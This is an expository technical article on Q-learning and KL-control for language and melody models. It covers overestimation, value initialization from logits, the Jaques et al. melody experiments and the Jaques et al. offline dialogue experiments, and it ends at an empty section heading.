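# How value estimates diverge from the pretrained model in reinforcement learning of language models

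## Language models, value estimates and the pretrained prior

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding the text it writes. Some methods use value estimates, which predict how much reward each possible next word will eventually bring. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied one such method, Q-learning, to chatbots that learned from recorded conversations. Without a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model they started as, the chatbots drifted from it quickly and kept drifting. Their value estimates became a poor guide to ordinary language. When the researchers took several candidate next words from the pretrained model and kept the one with the highest estimate, they got implausible words and replies that were close to random.

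Given a piece of text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) a probability of coming next. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by predicting the next token across a large body of human writing. The prior is a copy of the model frozen after pretraining. Papers also call it the reference model, or the behaviour model if it was fitted to the training data. Reinforcement learning changes a second copy, so the prior remains a record of what ordinary text looks like.

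### Text as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. When a language model writes text, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. This transition is deterministic, since appending "morning" to "good" always gives "good morning". Dialogue is an exception. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen et al., 2020) treats the human partner as the environment, so after each chatbot reply the state also gains the partner's answer, which can't be predicted with certainty.

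Reward tends to come late in a model's output. *B-Coder* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write programs and gave it no reward before the last token. The reward was 1 if the program passed all its tests, −0.3 if it failed any, −0.6 if it would not run and −1 if it would not compile.

Language models also choose from an unusually large number of actions. Jaques and colleagues (2020) counted about 8 actions in a typical video game, compared with 20,000 tokens in their chatbot's vocabulary. A ten-token reply can therefore take roughly 10⁴³ forms, and any set of recorded conversations covers almost none of them.

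A policy is the rule the model in training uses to pick its next token. The state value, V(s), is the expected reward from the partial text s if the policy writes the rest. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected reward if token a comes next and the policy writes everything after it. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over possible next tokens, weighted by the probability that the policy picks each one. For example, if the policy picks a token with action value 0.5 with probability 0.9 and a token with action value 1 with probability 0.1, the state value is 0.55. Both values are defined only for a particular policy.

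Researchers can measure a state's value directly by letting the policy finish the text many times and averaging the rewards. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) explains that, for mathematics problems with a known answer, this average is the success rate from that point on. The method has no systematic error, but it requires many completions for every point in every text, so researchers usually train a network to predict the value instead.

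### Q-learning and bootstrapping

In Q-learning that network is a Q-network, which reads a partial text and outputs one action value for every token in the vocabulary. Each training example consists of a state s, a token a, a reward r and the next state s′. The update, in the simple form that Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give for a table of values, and with a target network added, is

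Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′) )

where the maximum runs over all tokens a′ that could come next. The step size α sets how far one update moves the estimate. The discount γ shrinks later rewards; work on language sets it at 1 or just below. Q⁻ is the target network, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe as a copy of the Q-network that stays fixed for a number of steps before the trainer refreshes it.

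The expression in the large brackets is the target. Only r comes from the data, and the rest is the network's own estimate for the next step. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose the recordings contain the reply "good morning", which received a reward of 1 at the end. All estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the trainer refreshes the target network after each pass through the data.

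| After pass | Estimate for "good" | Estimate for "morning" after "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first pass, the value of "morning" moves halfway to the reward, while the value of "good" stays at 0 because the target network still holds zeros. On the second pass, the target for "good" is 0.5, the value "morning" reached on the first. The reward moves back one token per pass, which is slow for long texts. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, reject one-step targets for language models because the score for a reply arrives only at its last token. They blend in longer stretches of observed reward, using a setting λ that runs from 0 (the one-step target, with low noise and high bias) to 1 (the full observed return, with high noise and no bias).

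Bootstrapping also passes errors back in the same way. The recordings never contain "good purple", but the network still estimates a value for "purple" after "good", as it does for every token. If that estimate happens to be 3, the maximum selects it, and the next target for "good" is 3, three times the largest reward in the data. A single update then raises the estimate for "good" from 0.5 to 1.75.

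### Measuring distance from the prior

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the prior. At a given state it is the sum, over all tokens, of π(a) · ln( π(a) / p(a) ), where π(a) is the policy's probability for the token and p(a) the prior's. Take a vocabulary of three tokens to which the prior gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

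0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.376 − 0.110 − 0.069 = 0.197

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the policy puts weight on tokens to which the prior gives almost no probability. For a whole reply, Brown and colleagues add up the divergences at each position and average over the replies the policy generates. Subtracting a multiple of this sum from the reward gives KL-control, the penalty that kept the 2019 chatbots close to the prior.

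The KL divergence between a policy and the pretrained prior measures how much their distributions over text differ, not whether the value estimates are correct. Estimates for the policy's own text could be accurate even if the policy is far from the prior, or inaccurate even if it is close.

### Likelihood scores as a starting point for values

Yu and colleagues found it extremely hard to train a Q-network for text from random weights, and Brown and colleagues identify initialization as a key barrier to using action values with language models. A pretrained language model can supply the starting weights because, like a Q-network, it reads a partial text and outputs one number for each possible next token. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues copied a pretrained model's weights into both the Q-network and the target network, expecting this to stabilize the estimates and reduce overestimation.

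Using a language model's logits as initial value estimates is odd, because logits don't measure expected reward. They are raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A high logit for "the" means that people often write "the" in that place. The initial value estimates therefore rank tokens by how common they are in that context, and training has to replace this ranking with one by reward. It can do so reliably only for tokens that the data cover. The scores of the other tokens also shift, since all outputs share the same weights, but no training target determines what those scores should be.

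The overall level of the logits is also arbitrary. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10, so pretraining does not determine the level. Read as action values, both 12 and 2 are too high for a reply that can earn at most 1. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which the researchers kept training logits as action values, notes that the gap between the initial logits and the final values can be considerable and can differ from state to state.

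The practice has a justification. In one well-studied family of policies, a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its action value divided by a temperature. If the pretrained model belonged to that family, its logits times the temperature would be action values, up to an unknown constant for each state. Yu and colleagues therefore use the logits for the differences in value between tokens and train a separate V to supply the constant, so more common tokens start with higher values. Brown and colleagues write the action value as τ · ln( π(a) / p(a) ) + V(s), where π is the policy, p is the pretrained model and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Because π equals p at the start, the logarithm is 0, and all tokens in a given state have the same value until the data show a difference. Both networks start with the pretrained model's token probabilities, but in Brown's the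 preference for common tokens comes from the prior p rather than from the value estimates.

### Right for another policy, or right for none

When Jaques and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the estimates for the prior's language "become unrealistic", the phrase left room for two different faults.

One is policy mismatch, where an estimate that is right for one policy is used for text that another policy will continue. Suppose the original model finishes a half-written proof correctly 20% of the time and the trained model 80%. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof, the state value is 0.2 under the original model and 0.8 under the trained one. A network that has learned either value perfectly is off by 0.6 for the other model, even though the text is the same. The same problem arises when researchers grade a step of a mathematical solution by having a model complete the solution from there, as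 they often do. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this score measures the completing model's chance of reaching the answer, which can be a poor indicator of whether the step is correct.

A model that is better at mathematics can still misjudge how likely a weaker model is to succeed. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to estimate how likely a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, was to finish partial solutions correctly. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164. It fell to 0.129 when the prompt gave the small model's size and average success rate and asked GPT-5 to judge that model's ability. A value model they trained on the small model's actual results had an error of 0.051. Some of that last improvement may come from general practice at the task, so the drop from 0.164 to 0.129 is clearer evidence that accurate estimates depend on information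 about the model being evaluated.

The policy keeps changing during training, and its value function changes with it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with the reward model, which trainers can leave fixed. *V_0* (2026) uses the term "coupling dilemma" for the burden of repeatedly retraining a value model to keep up with the policy.

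The best token can still have the highest value estimate despite policy mismatch, for example if every estimate is 0.6 too low. Mismatch does harm when it changes the tokens' ranking. Suppose one token starts a short proof that both models complete half the time, and another starts a long proof that only the trained model can complete. Estimates based on the pretrained model would rank the first token higher, even if the trained model succeeds more often after the second.

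The other fault is extrapolation error, in which the value estimate isn't correct for any policy, except by chance. Fujimoto and colleagues coined the term for unrealistic values of state–action pairs that are missing from the training data, like the 3 for "purple". They trace the error to several sources. Data may be missing. A small sample may misrepresent what follows an action, which in text can happen only where a human answer enters the state. The training loss may also give most weight to what is common in the data and so neglect what the current policy does. This last source overlaps with policy mismatch, since in both cases the data come from the wrong policy, but the resulting errors still differ in kind.

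A small difference between the policy being trained and the one collecting the data can be enough to make value estimates diverge. In one experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents simultaneously to control a simulated hopping robot. Both learned from the same data, but only one collected it. The collector's value estimates stayed stable, while the other agent's diverged, and that agent performed worse in every trial. Robot control involves continuous movements, so the size of the effect here is weak evidence of its size in text generation.

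In principle, sampling can distinguish policy mismatch from extrapolation error. One can have the original and trained models each complete the text a few hundred times, then compare the value estimate with each model's average reward. An estimate that matches the original model's average but not the trained model's suggests policy mismatch. If it matches neither, extrapolation error is a likely cause, though a value network that has not trained for long enough would give the same result.

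### Why a maximum overestimates

The maximum in the Q-learning target prevents errors in the value estimates from cancelling out. Suppose two tokens are each truly worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently off by 0.1, up or down with equal chance. The larger estimate is 0.6 in three cases out of four and 0.4 in the fourth, so it averages 0.55 even though each estimate is unbiased. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to make the general point that the average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the averages.

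Choosing the highest value estimate tends to overstate the true value, and having more options usually makes the overestimate larger. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if m actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. The overestimate is 0.33 for two actions, 0.78 for eight and 0.9999 for a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, close to the maximum of 1. Restricting the choice to ten tokens still gives 0.82. These figures exaggerate the problem for real text, where tokens differ in true value and similar tokens probably have correlated errors. But van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that, even without independence, the highest estimate is above the true value whenever the errors on equally good actions average to zero but are not all zero.

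Bootstrapping then spreads the overestimation to earlier tokens. In practice its size varies from state to state, so it can change the ranking of actions, which a uniform overestimation would not. In Atari games where the overestimation was extreme, van Hasselt and colleagues saw scores fall when it began. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, selects the action with one set of weights and estimates its value with another, so an error that favors an action in the first set does not necessarily recur in the second. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the common version, which uses the target network as the second set, as only a partial fix. For language models, Jaques and colleagues noted in 2019 that it is unclear how to obtain several independent Q-networks if they all start from the same pretrained weights.

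A model that can try things out corrects an overestimate by picking the overrated token, receiving a poor reward and lowering the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this correction because it works from a fixed set of recorded data. If the network values "purple" after "good" at 3 and no recorded conversation contains the phrase, the data include no puzzled human reply to it that would lower the estimate.

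## Melody and molecule models tuned by Q-learning

Three years before the chatbot experiments, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, applied Q-learning to a network that composes melodies. They called the method RL Tuner, then published it in 2017 as Sequence Tutor, with molecules as a second application. The melody network trained on melodies it composed itself, and a program scored every note. Unlike the chatbots, it could therefore correct an overestimate by trying the note. The melody experiments therefore mainly test whether a network forgets what it learned from real songs once a reward for something else starts to change its weights.

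### The pretrained network and its three copies

The starting point was the Note RNN, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The researchers trained it on melodies from 30,000 songs to predict the next event. Each event lasts a sixteenth of a bar, and there are 38 kinds: 36 pitches over three octaves, a "note off" event that begins a rest, and a "no event" that prolongs whatever came before. The trained network correctly predicted 92% of events in validation melodies.

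Even so, the model's own melodies were dull, and 63.3% of their notes belonged to runs that repeated one tone too often. *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the lead author's account of the work for Magenta, a music-generation team at Google Brain, compares the melodies to machine-written text that spells words correctly but changes subject from sisters to submarines within a paragraph.

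RL Tuner starts with three copies of the Note RNN. The first becomes the Q-network, whose 38 outputs now serve as action values. The second is the target network, whose weights move 1% of the way towards the Q-network's at each update. The third, the prior, stays frozen and supplies p(a), the probability that the original network gave to each next note.

Earlier researchers had also pretrained a sequence model and then applied reinforcement learning. MIXER, for example, first learned to translate by predicting the next word, then trained on more and more of each sentence using a reward for matching a reference translation. In such methods, pretraining provides a good starting policy, which training on the reward can overwrite. That is acceptable if the reward covers everything the researchers want. Jaques and colleagues thought this unrealistic for music and language, where the true reward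 is unavailable or imperfect. They said their own scoring rules were neither exhaustive nor strictly necessary for good composition, and a network that forgot the songs it had learned might find a simple tune that exploited those rules. They wanted the reward to correct particular faults while most of the network's knowledge still came from data.

### From reward to KL-control

KL-control turns this aim into an objective a network can maximize. The derivation starts by treating success as a random event. Suppose the prior generates a whole sequence τ with total reward r(τ), and the sequence "succeeds" with probability exp( r(τ)/c ), where c is a positive constant. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010) uses the same construction with non-negative costs, which keeps the probability at or below 1. Subtracting a constant from all rewards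 has the same effect.

Let q be any other distribution over sequences. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound on the log-probability of success:

ln P(success) = ln Σ p(τ) · exp( r(τ)/c ) ≥ E_q[ r(τ)/c + ln p(τ) − ln q(τ) ] = E_q[ r(τ)/c ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The right-hand side is the average reward under q, divided by c, minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. A model that writes one token at a time defines such a q. Because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the divergence splits into one term per step, and the objective becomes

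maximize E_π[ Σ ( r_t/c − KL(π ‖ p) at step t ) ]

For a single choice, the best policy is π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( r(a)/c ), which is the prior reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by c. Suppose the prior over three tokens is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward is 1 for the second token and 0 for the others. With c = 2, the policy is 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. With c = 0.5, it is 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. In both cases the first and third tokens keep their original ratio of 5 to 2, because they have the same reward.

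Multiplying the objective by c gives reward minus c times the KL divergence, so a larger c holds the policy closer to the prior. The penalty is still an option in current tools for training language models. In its documentation, Thinking Machines, a company that offers such a tool, leaves the penalty off by default, suggests starting with a coefficient of 0.05, and warns that 0.1 or more may slow the growth of reward. The melody experiments used c = 0.5, but this value is not comparable with those coefficients because the rewards were on a different scale, where a single bad note could lower the melody network's reward by 100 points.

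### Three training rules

For one token, the KL-control reward is r/c + ln p(a) − ln π(a). The first two terms are easy to include in a Q-learning reward because the frozen copy provides p. The third term, −ln π(a), depends on the policy being trained. Its average over the policy's choices is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

The researchers tried one rule without the entropy term and two with it. In the table below, r is the score from the music rules, s′ is the state after the chosen note, and the superscript minus marks the target network.

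| Rule | Training target for action a | How the model picks a note |
|---|---|---|
| Log-prior Q-learning | ln p(a) + r/c + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′) | the note with the highest Q |
| Ψ-learning | ln p(a) + r/c + γ · ln Σ exp Ψ⁻(s′, a′) | in proportion to exp Ψ(s, a) |
| G-learning | r/c + γ · ln Σ p(a′) · exp G⁻(s′, a′) | in proportion to p(a) · exp G(s, a) |

Log-prior Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning with ln p added to the reward. A note now scores well if it obeys the rules and was also likely in the original songs. Rawlik and colleagues had already proved that this is exactly KL-control when the search is limited to deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same state. KL-control also includes the policy's entropy in its objective, but a deterministic policy has zero entropy, so omitting that term makes no difference.

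Ψ-learning keeps the log prior in the target and replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated values. This restores the entropy term. A maximum depends only on the best next note, while a log-sum-exp also includes the alternatives, so a state with several good continuations gets a higher value than a state with one.

G-learning leaves the prior out of the learned values. The network learns only a correction, G, which is positive for notes that lead to more reward, and the model multiplies the prior back in when it picks a note. Substituting Ψ = ln p + G into the Ψ target gives the G target, so the two rules have the same exact solution and the same policy. They differ only in whether the network has to learn the prior too. Later work steered frozen language models with values of the same form as G.

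The term ln Σ p(a′) · exp G(s′, a′) is the value of the next state under the best KL-controlled policy. Suppose two notes each have a prior probability of 0.5, and their G values are 2 and 0. The average under the prior is 1 and the maximum is 2. The formula gives 1.43, which is below the maximum because raising the better note's probability above 0.5 incurs a KL penalty.

This in-between value was the original attraction of G-learning, which Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) proposed in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* as a remedy for the overestimation that taking a maximum causes. They used a uniform prior and a parameter β that controls how far the update may depart from it. At β = 0, the update averages over actions according to the prior, which undervalues a state from which a better policy could do well. As β goes to infinity, the update becomes Q-learning,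 which overvalues noisy options. Since the target changes continuously between these extremes, some β in between must have neither bias. They couldn't compute that β, so they raised β in proportion to the number of updates. In two gridworld mazes with noisy costs, G-learning produced better value estimates and better policies than five other methods, including Double Q-learning.

For melodies, Jaques and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with the Note RNN and did not phase out its influence, so as to preserve what it had learned. They also used the frozen Note RNN as the prior in Ψ-learning. In the version by Rawlik and colleagues, the prior at each iteration is the policy from the previous iteration. This limits the size of each step but not the total distance travelled, and the method aims at the same policy as unpenalized reinforcement learning. A pretrained network could therefore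 take small steps that eventually carry it arbitrarily far from the songs it was trained on, which a frozen prior prevents.

### The rules without any reward

A short calculation, derived here rather than taken from the 2016 paper, shows how well each rule preserves the prior. It assumes that the task reward r is zero everywhere, that melodies have a fixed length, and that the network learns its targets perfectly, so the outcome depends only on the rule. With no task reward, the optimal policy under KL-control is the prior itself, and the divergence is zero.

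Plain Q-learning, without the log prior, fails because it drives every Q-value to zero. The target for the last note is the reward, which is zero, and the target for each earlier note is γ times the highest Q-value at the next note, which is also zero. A softmax over equal values is uniform, so the network would play each of its 38 events with probability 1/38, or 2.6%. Initializing it with the Note RNN's weights only determines where training starts.

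Ψ-learning preserves the prior. If Ψ = ln p, then the log-sum-exp at the next state is the logarithm of the sum of all probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0. The target is then ln p(a), which equals the current value, so training does not change it. Sampling in proportion to exp Ψ returns the prior exactly. In G-learning the corresponding solution is G = 0, for which p · exp G is again p. Both solutions hold for any discount γ. Fox and colleagues also prove that, when γ is below 1, a full G update multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of values by at most γ. G-learning therefore has only one solution, and exact updates approach it from any starting values.

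Log-prior Q-learning keeps some of the prior but distorts it. Without discounting, its value for a token is the log-probability of that token plus the log-probability of the single most likely continuation. Take two tokens with prior probability 0.5 each. After the first, the best continuation has probability 0.9. After the second, ten continuations are equally likely, so the best has 0.1. The values are

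Q(first) = ln 0.5 + ln 0.9 = ln 0.45

Q(second) = ln 0.5 + ln 0.1 = ln 0.05

A softmax turns these into 0.9 and 0.1, although the prior gave the two tokens equal probability. Ψ-learning sums the probabilities of all continuations, which total 1 after either token, so both stay at 0.5. The maximum in log-prior Q-learning thus penalizes a token for having varied continuations, even though no reward favors predictability.

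Discounting weakens the effect. The melody experiments used γ = 0.5, and if the continuations are one note long, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. But the published rule always picks the note with the highest value instead of sampling from a softmax, so it would choose the first token every time. Without task reward or discounting, it would always produce the most probable sequence under the prior.

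### Teaching the melody network some rules

Jaques and colleagues adapted the reward rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint. Notes should stay in one key, and the melody should begin and end on the tonic, the key's home note. A tone should not sound more than four times in a row unless a rest or a held note intervenes. After a large leap the melody should turn back, and its highest and lowest notes should each occur only once. The network also earned reward for motifs, meaning bars with at least three different notes, and for repeating them. It lost reward if the melody correlated too strongly with itself one, two or three beats later.

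Every version trained for a million iterations. At γ = 0.5, a reward four events ahead is discounted to about 6% of its full size, so the values mainly reflect rewards within roughly the next beat. Work on language usually uses a higher γ, which makes values harder to learn because they depend on text much further away. The melody results are weak evidence about that case.

The researchers then generated 100,000 melodies from each model and counted how often they followed the rules.

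| Measure | Note RNN | Log-prior Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in an excessive repetition | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes that form part of a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Large leaps followed by a turn back | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies whose highest note occurs once | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
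| Melodies that begin on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |

Excessive repetition almost disappeared under all three rules because each excessively repeated note carried a penalty of 100 points. Dividing that penalty by c = 0.5 and exponentiating multiplies the note's weight by e⁻²⁰⁰, which no preference in the prior can offset. A unique highest note earned only 3 points at the end of a melody, and fewer melodies had one after tuning. The prior affects the choice of notes only where the reward is zero or small.

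Some of the other changes were not improvements either. Jaques and colleagues write that the log-prior Q and Ψ models learned to play in key, but the Note RNN already stayed in key more strictly. Repeated motifs rose from 0.007% of notes to only about 0.1%.

G-learning did worse than Ψ-learning on most measures, even though the two rules have the same exact solution. The difference must therefore come from how the networks learned, not from the objective. Jaques and colleagues also heard more repeated notes in the G melodies. They suggest that multiplying directly by p causes this, since the Note RNN strongly favours repetition, but a perfectly trained Ψ contains the same factor.

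The starting weights are another possible explanation. All the models began as copies of the Note RNN, whose outputs are ln p plus a constant for each state. If those outputs are treated as Ψ, the initial policy matches the prior, which is the right place to start. If they are treated as G, ln p is counted twice, because the picking rule already includes it, and the initial policy is proportional to p². A prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 becomes about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The G network's initial policy would then favor the Note RNN's most common choices too strongly, and training would have to correct this. This is an inference from the equations, and a million updates may have erased the effect. Later methods for language models calibrate the initial values to avoid such a mismatch.

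### How much of the prior survived

To measure the penalty's effect, Jaques and colleagues trained another model from the same starting weights, using the music-rule reward without the log prior. Every 100,000 steps, they generated 100 melodies from each model and averaged the log-probability that the frozen Note RNN assigned to the notes.

The average log probability fell for all the models as they learned the rules. It fell furthest for the model trained on reward alone, to −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026 per note. By comparison, the Note RNN's log perplexity on validation melodies was 0.2536, or a probability of roughly 0.78 per note. All three versions with a prior scored higher than the reward-only model, and a larger c could raise their averages further. The reward-only model started from the same pretrained weights, so those weights alone did not preserve the prior, as expected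 from the zero-reward calculation for plain Q-learning.

Jaques and colleagues describe the reward-only model as essentially random with respect to the Note RNN's distribution, because its average log-probability of −3.64 corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, or 1/38, and there are 38 possible events. This somewhat overstates the loss. Choosing uniformly among the 38 events would give an average of −3.64 only if the Note RNN's distribution were also uniform. It was far from uniform, so uniform choices would have scored much lower. The reward-only model must have kept some of the Note RNN's patterns or relearned them from the rules.

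Average log-probability is also a crude measure of how much a model has retained. A model that always chose the prior's most probable note would score higher than the prior's own samples, but it would have no variety. G-learning, for example, had the highest average of the three, yet 28.7% of its notes lay outside the key, against 0.1% for the Note RNN. A model could get both results by playing an unusual note and then holding or repeating it, since the Note RNN assigns repetition a high probability. Measuring the full KL divergence would have shown a loss of variety that the log-probability term alone leaves out.

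In 192 comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, participants heard two randomly chosen melodies and rated which they liked better. They rated melodies from all three tuned models significantly higher than those from the Note RNN (p < 0.001). They also rated log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning above G-learning, with no significant difference between the first two. The distortion in log-prior Q-learning therefore did no audible harm, but this test could easily miss it, because someone who hears only two melodies can't tell whether a model writes much the same tune every time.

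Listeners compared four models, but the reward-only model was not one of them. Their ratings therefore show that the music rules combined with a penalty for leaving the prior beat the untuned network, but not that the penalty made the melodies more pleasant than the rules alone would have. The evidence for that claim is the log-probability curve and the researchers' own listening. They noticed, for example, that one log-prior Q melody ended with a seemingly familiar riff.

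### Molecules and other sequences

The 2017 version adds a task from chemistry. Chemists often write a molecule as a string of characters, so a recurrent network can learn to generate molecules by predicting the next character, just as the Note RNN predicts the next note. As with melodies, the network learns from data what such strings look like, and the reward encourages properties that prediction alone does not deliver. Errors matter more than in music, because one wrong character can leave a string that describes no molecule. Jaques and colleagues report promising results on adherence to the task's rules. They used molecules as a further demonstration but compared the three training rules on melodies, so the evidence for choosing among those rules comes from music.

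Jaques and her colleagues expected KL-control to help with text as well, such as in a system that replies "How are you?" to everything. In 2019, Jaques applied it to dialogue.

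## Dialogue models trained by Q-learning on recorded conversations

Unlike the melody network, the chatbots could not experiment during training, because Jaques and colleagues did not want a half-trained bot to try things out on people or learn abusive language from them. They trained the new bots only on recorded conversations between people and other bots, and let people talk to the new bots only after training.

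Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models by Q-learning on recorded conversations twice, in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 experiment used 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message and a bot's reply, and a base model with 95.4 million parameters. For the 2020 experiment, they collected 46,061 exchanges and used a base model with 76.6 million parameters. The 2020 paper's appendix reprints the 2019 ratings, so the two papers contain two sets of human ratings in total. The details below are from the 2020 experiment unless marked 2019.

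### The base model and the recordings

The base model, VHRED, consists of three recurrent networks. One encodes each message, another tracks the conversation, and the third generates the reply one token at a time. VHRED also draws a random vector for each reply, so the same conversation can lead to different replies. Its input was limited to the last five messages and its replies to 30 tokens, from a vocabulary of 20,000. The researchers had pretrained it on casual Reddit conversations, and they used it as both the prior and the starting point for the trained bots.

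The recordings came from a website where people chatted with over 40 dialogue models and could vote individual replies up or down. The models differed in architecture, training text (Reddit or film dialogue) and whether their supervised training had encouraged traits such as positive sentiment. Removing one-character replies, profanity and invalid messages left 45,179 exchanges.

At 30 tokens a reply, those exchanges contain at most 1.36 million token choices, and each one shows what followed only one of the 20,000 possible tokens. If a partial text occurs only once in the recordings, 19,999 of its 20,000 action values have no observed reward, and the Q-network must estimate them from similar texts or from its starting weights.

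The recorded conversations came from many different bots rather than from the prior. A penalty for diverging from the prior therefore keeps a bot close to ordinary language, but only indirectly close to the data. The 2019 preprint also proposed a prior that would be closer to the data because it averages the predictions of several models that produced the recordings.

### Eight rewards

Votes were too rare to make a good training signal, so the researchers wrote programs that computed 30 scores from the text of a conversation. They then checked which scores were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones, and built the reward from eight of the scores.

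| What the score depends on | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reaction | positive sentiment | 0.10 |
| | laughter | 0.10 |
| The user's message and the bot's reply | shared words | 0.15 |
| | similar meaning | 0.15 |
| The bot's own text | asking a question | 0.10 |
| | positive sentiment | 0.10 |
| | little repetition within a reply | 0.15 |
| | little repetition within a conversation | 0.15 |

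The sentiment score comes from a network that predicts which of 64 emojis would accompany a text, and the laughter score counts strings such as "ha" and "lol". A reply gets 0.5 for containing a question word and another 0.5 for a question mark. The repetition scores count repeated words but skip stop words, which are very common words that text-processing programs usually discard.

Only a fifth of the total reward weight depends on how the person reacts. Programs can compute the rest as soon as the bot finishes its reply, so a bot can get most of its reward by finding text that the programs score highly, even if the person doesn't like it.

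With a discount of 0.5, as in the melody experiments, only 0.2% of a reward given at the last token of a ten-token reply reaches the first token. In the versions with KL-control, each token is also credited immediately with its log-probability under the prior, so the prior has far more influence than the final reward on how a long reply begins.

### A pessimistic target from dropout

Clipped double Q-learning, a common remedy for the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum, trains two Q-networks independently and uses the lower of their estimates. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights are hardly independent, so Jaques and colleagues looked for a way to get several estimates from one network.

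They used dropout, a technique that switches off a random part of a network during each pass. Training with dropout normally helps a network to generalize. If the researchers leave it on while computing the target, the same text gives a slightly different estimate each time. They ran the target network five times and kept the lowest estimate for each token:

Q(s′, a′) = min over i = 1…5 of Q⁻(s′, a′; dᵢ)

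Here dᵢ is the random set of units switched off in pass i. Suppose five passes give "morning" values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and "purple" values of 3.0, 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 2.1. "Purple" has the higher mean, 1.28 against 0.5. The minimum is 0.4 for "morning" and −0.4 for "purple", so the maximum over tokens selects "morning". If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so taking the minimum penalizes tokens whose estimates vary between passes.

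The method assumes that estimates vary most where data are scarce. Jaques and colleagues relied on an earlier theoretical argument that the spread of a network's estimates under dropout approximates its uncertainty. But all five passes use the same weights, and taking the minimum does not remove an error they all share. If every pass had produced a value of about 3 for "purple", the target would still be about 3.

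### Five ways of training the bot

The five trained bots in the comparison start from the same weights and learn from the same rewards and recordings. They differ mainly in how much their training uses the prior.

| Bot | Where the prior enters after initialization |
|---|---|
| Batch Q | nowhere |
| Batch Q + MC | nowhere; the dropout minimum makes the target pessimistic |
| DBCQ | proposes the candidate tokens |
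| KL-control Q | adds ln p(a) to the reward for each token |
| KL-control Ψ | adds ln p(a) to the reward, with an entropy term |

Batch Q is ordinary Q-learning on a fixed batch of recordings. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, after the random passes.

DBCQ is a discrete-action version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to reduce extrapolation error. The original method learns from the data which actions are likely in a given state, samples a few of them, and takes the one with the highest value estimate. It was designed for robots, whose movements are continuous, and includes a second network that adjusts each sampled movement slightly. Tokens cannot be adjusted slightly, so the researchers left that network out. They used the pretrained language model to propose tokens, both when computing targets and when writing replies, so DBCQ writes only tokens that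 that model might have written itself. They also gave DBCQ the pessimistic target.

The two KL-control bots use the log-prior Q-learning and Ψ-learning rules from the melody experiments, with c = 2 instead of 0.5. The higher c gives the prior more weight, though the reward scales also differ. The name Way Off-Policy, from the title of the 2019 preprint, refers to the combination of KL-control, Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum.

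### Drift from the prior during training

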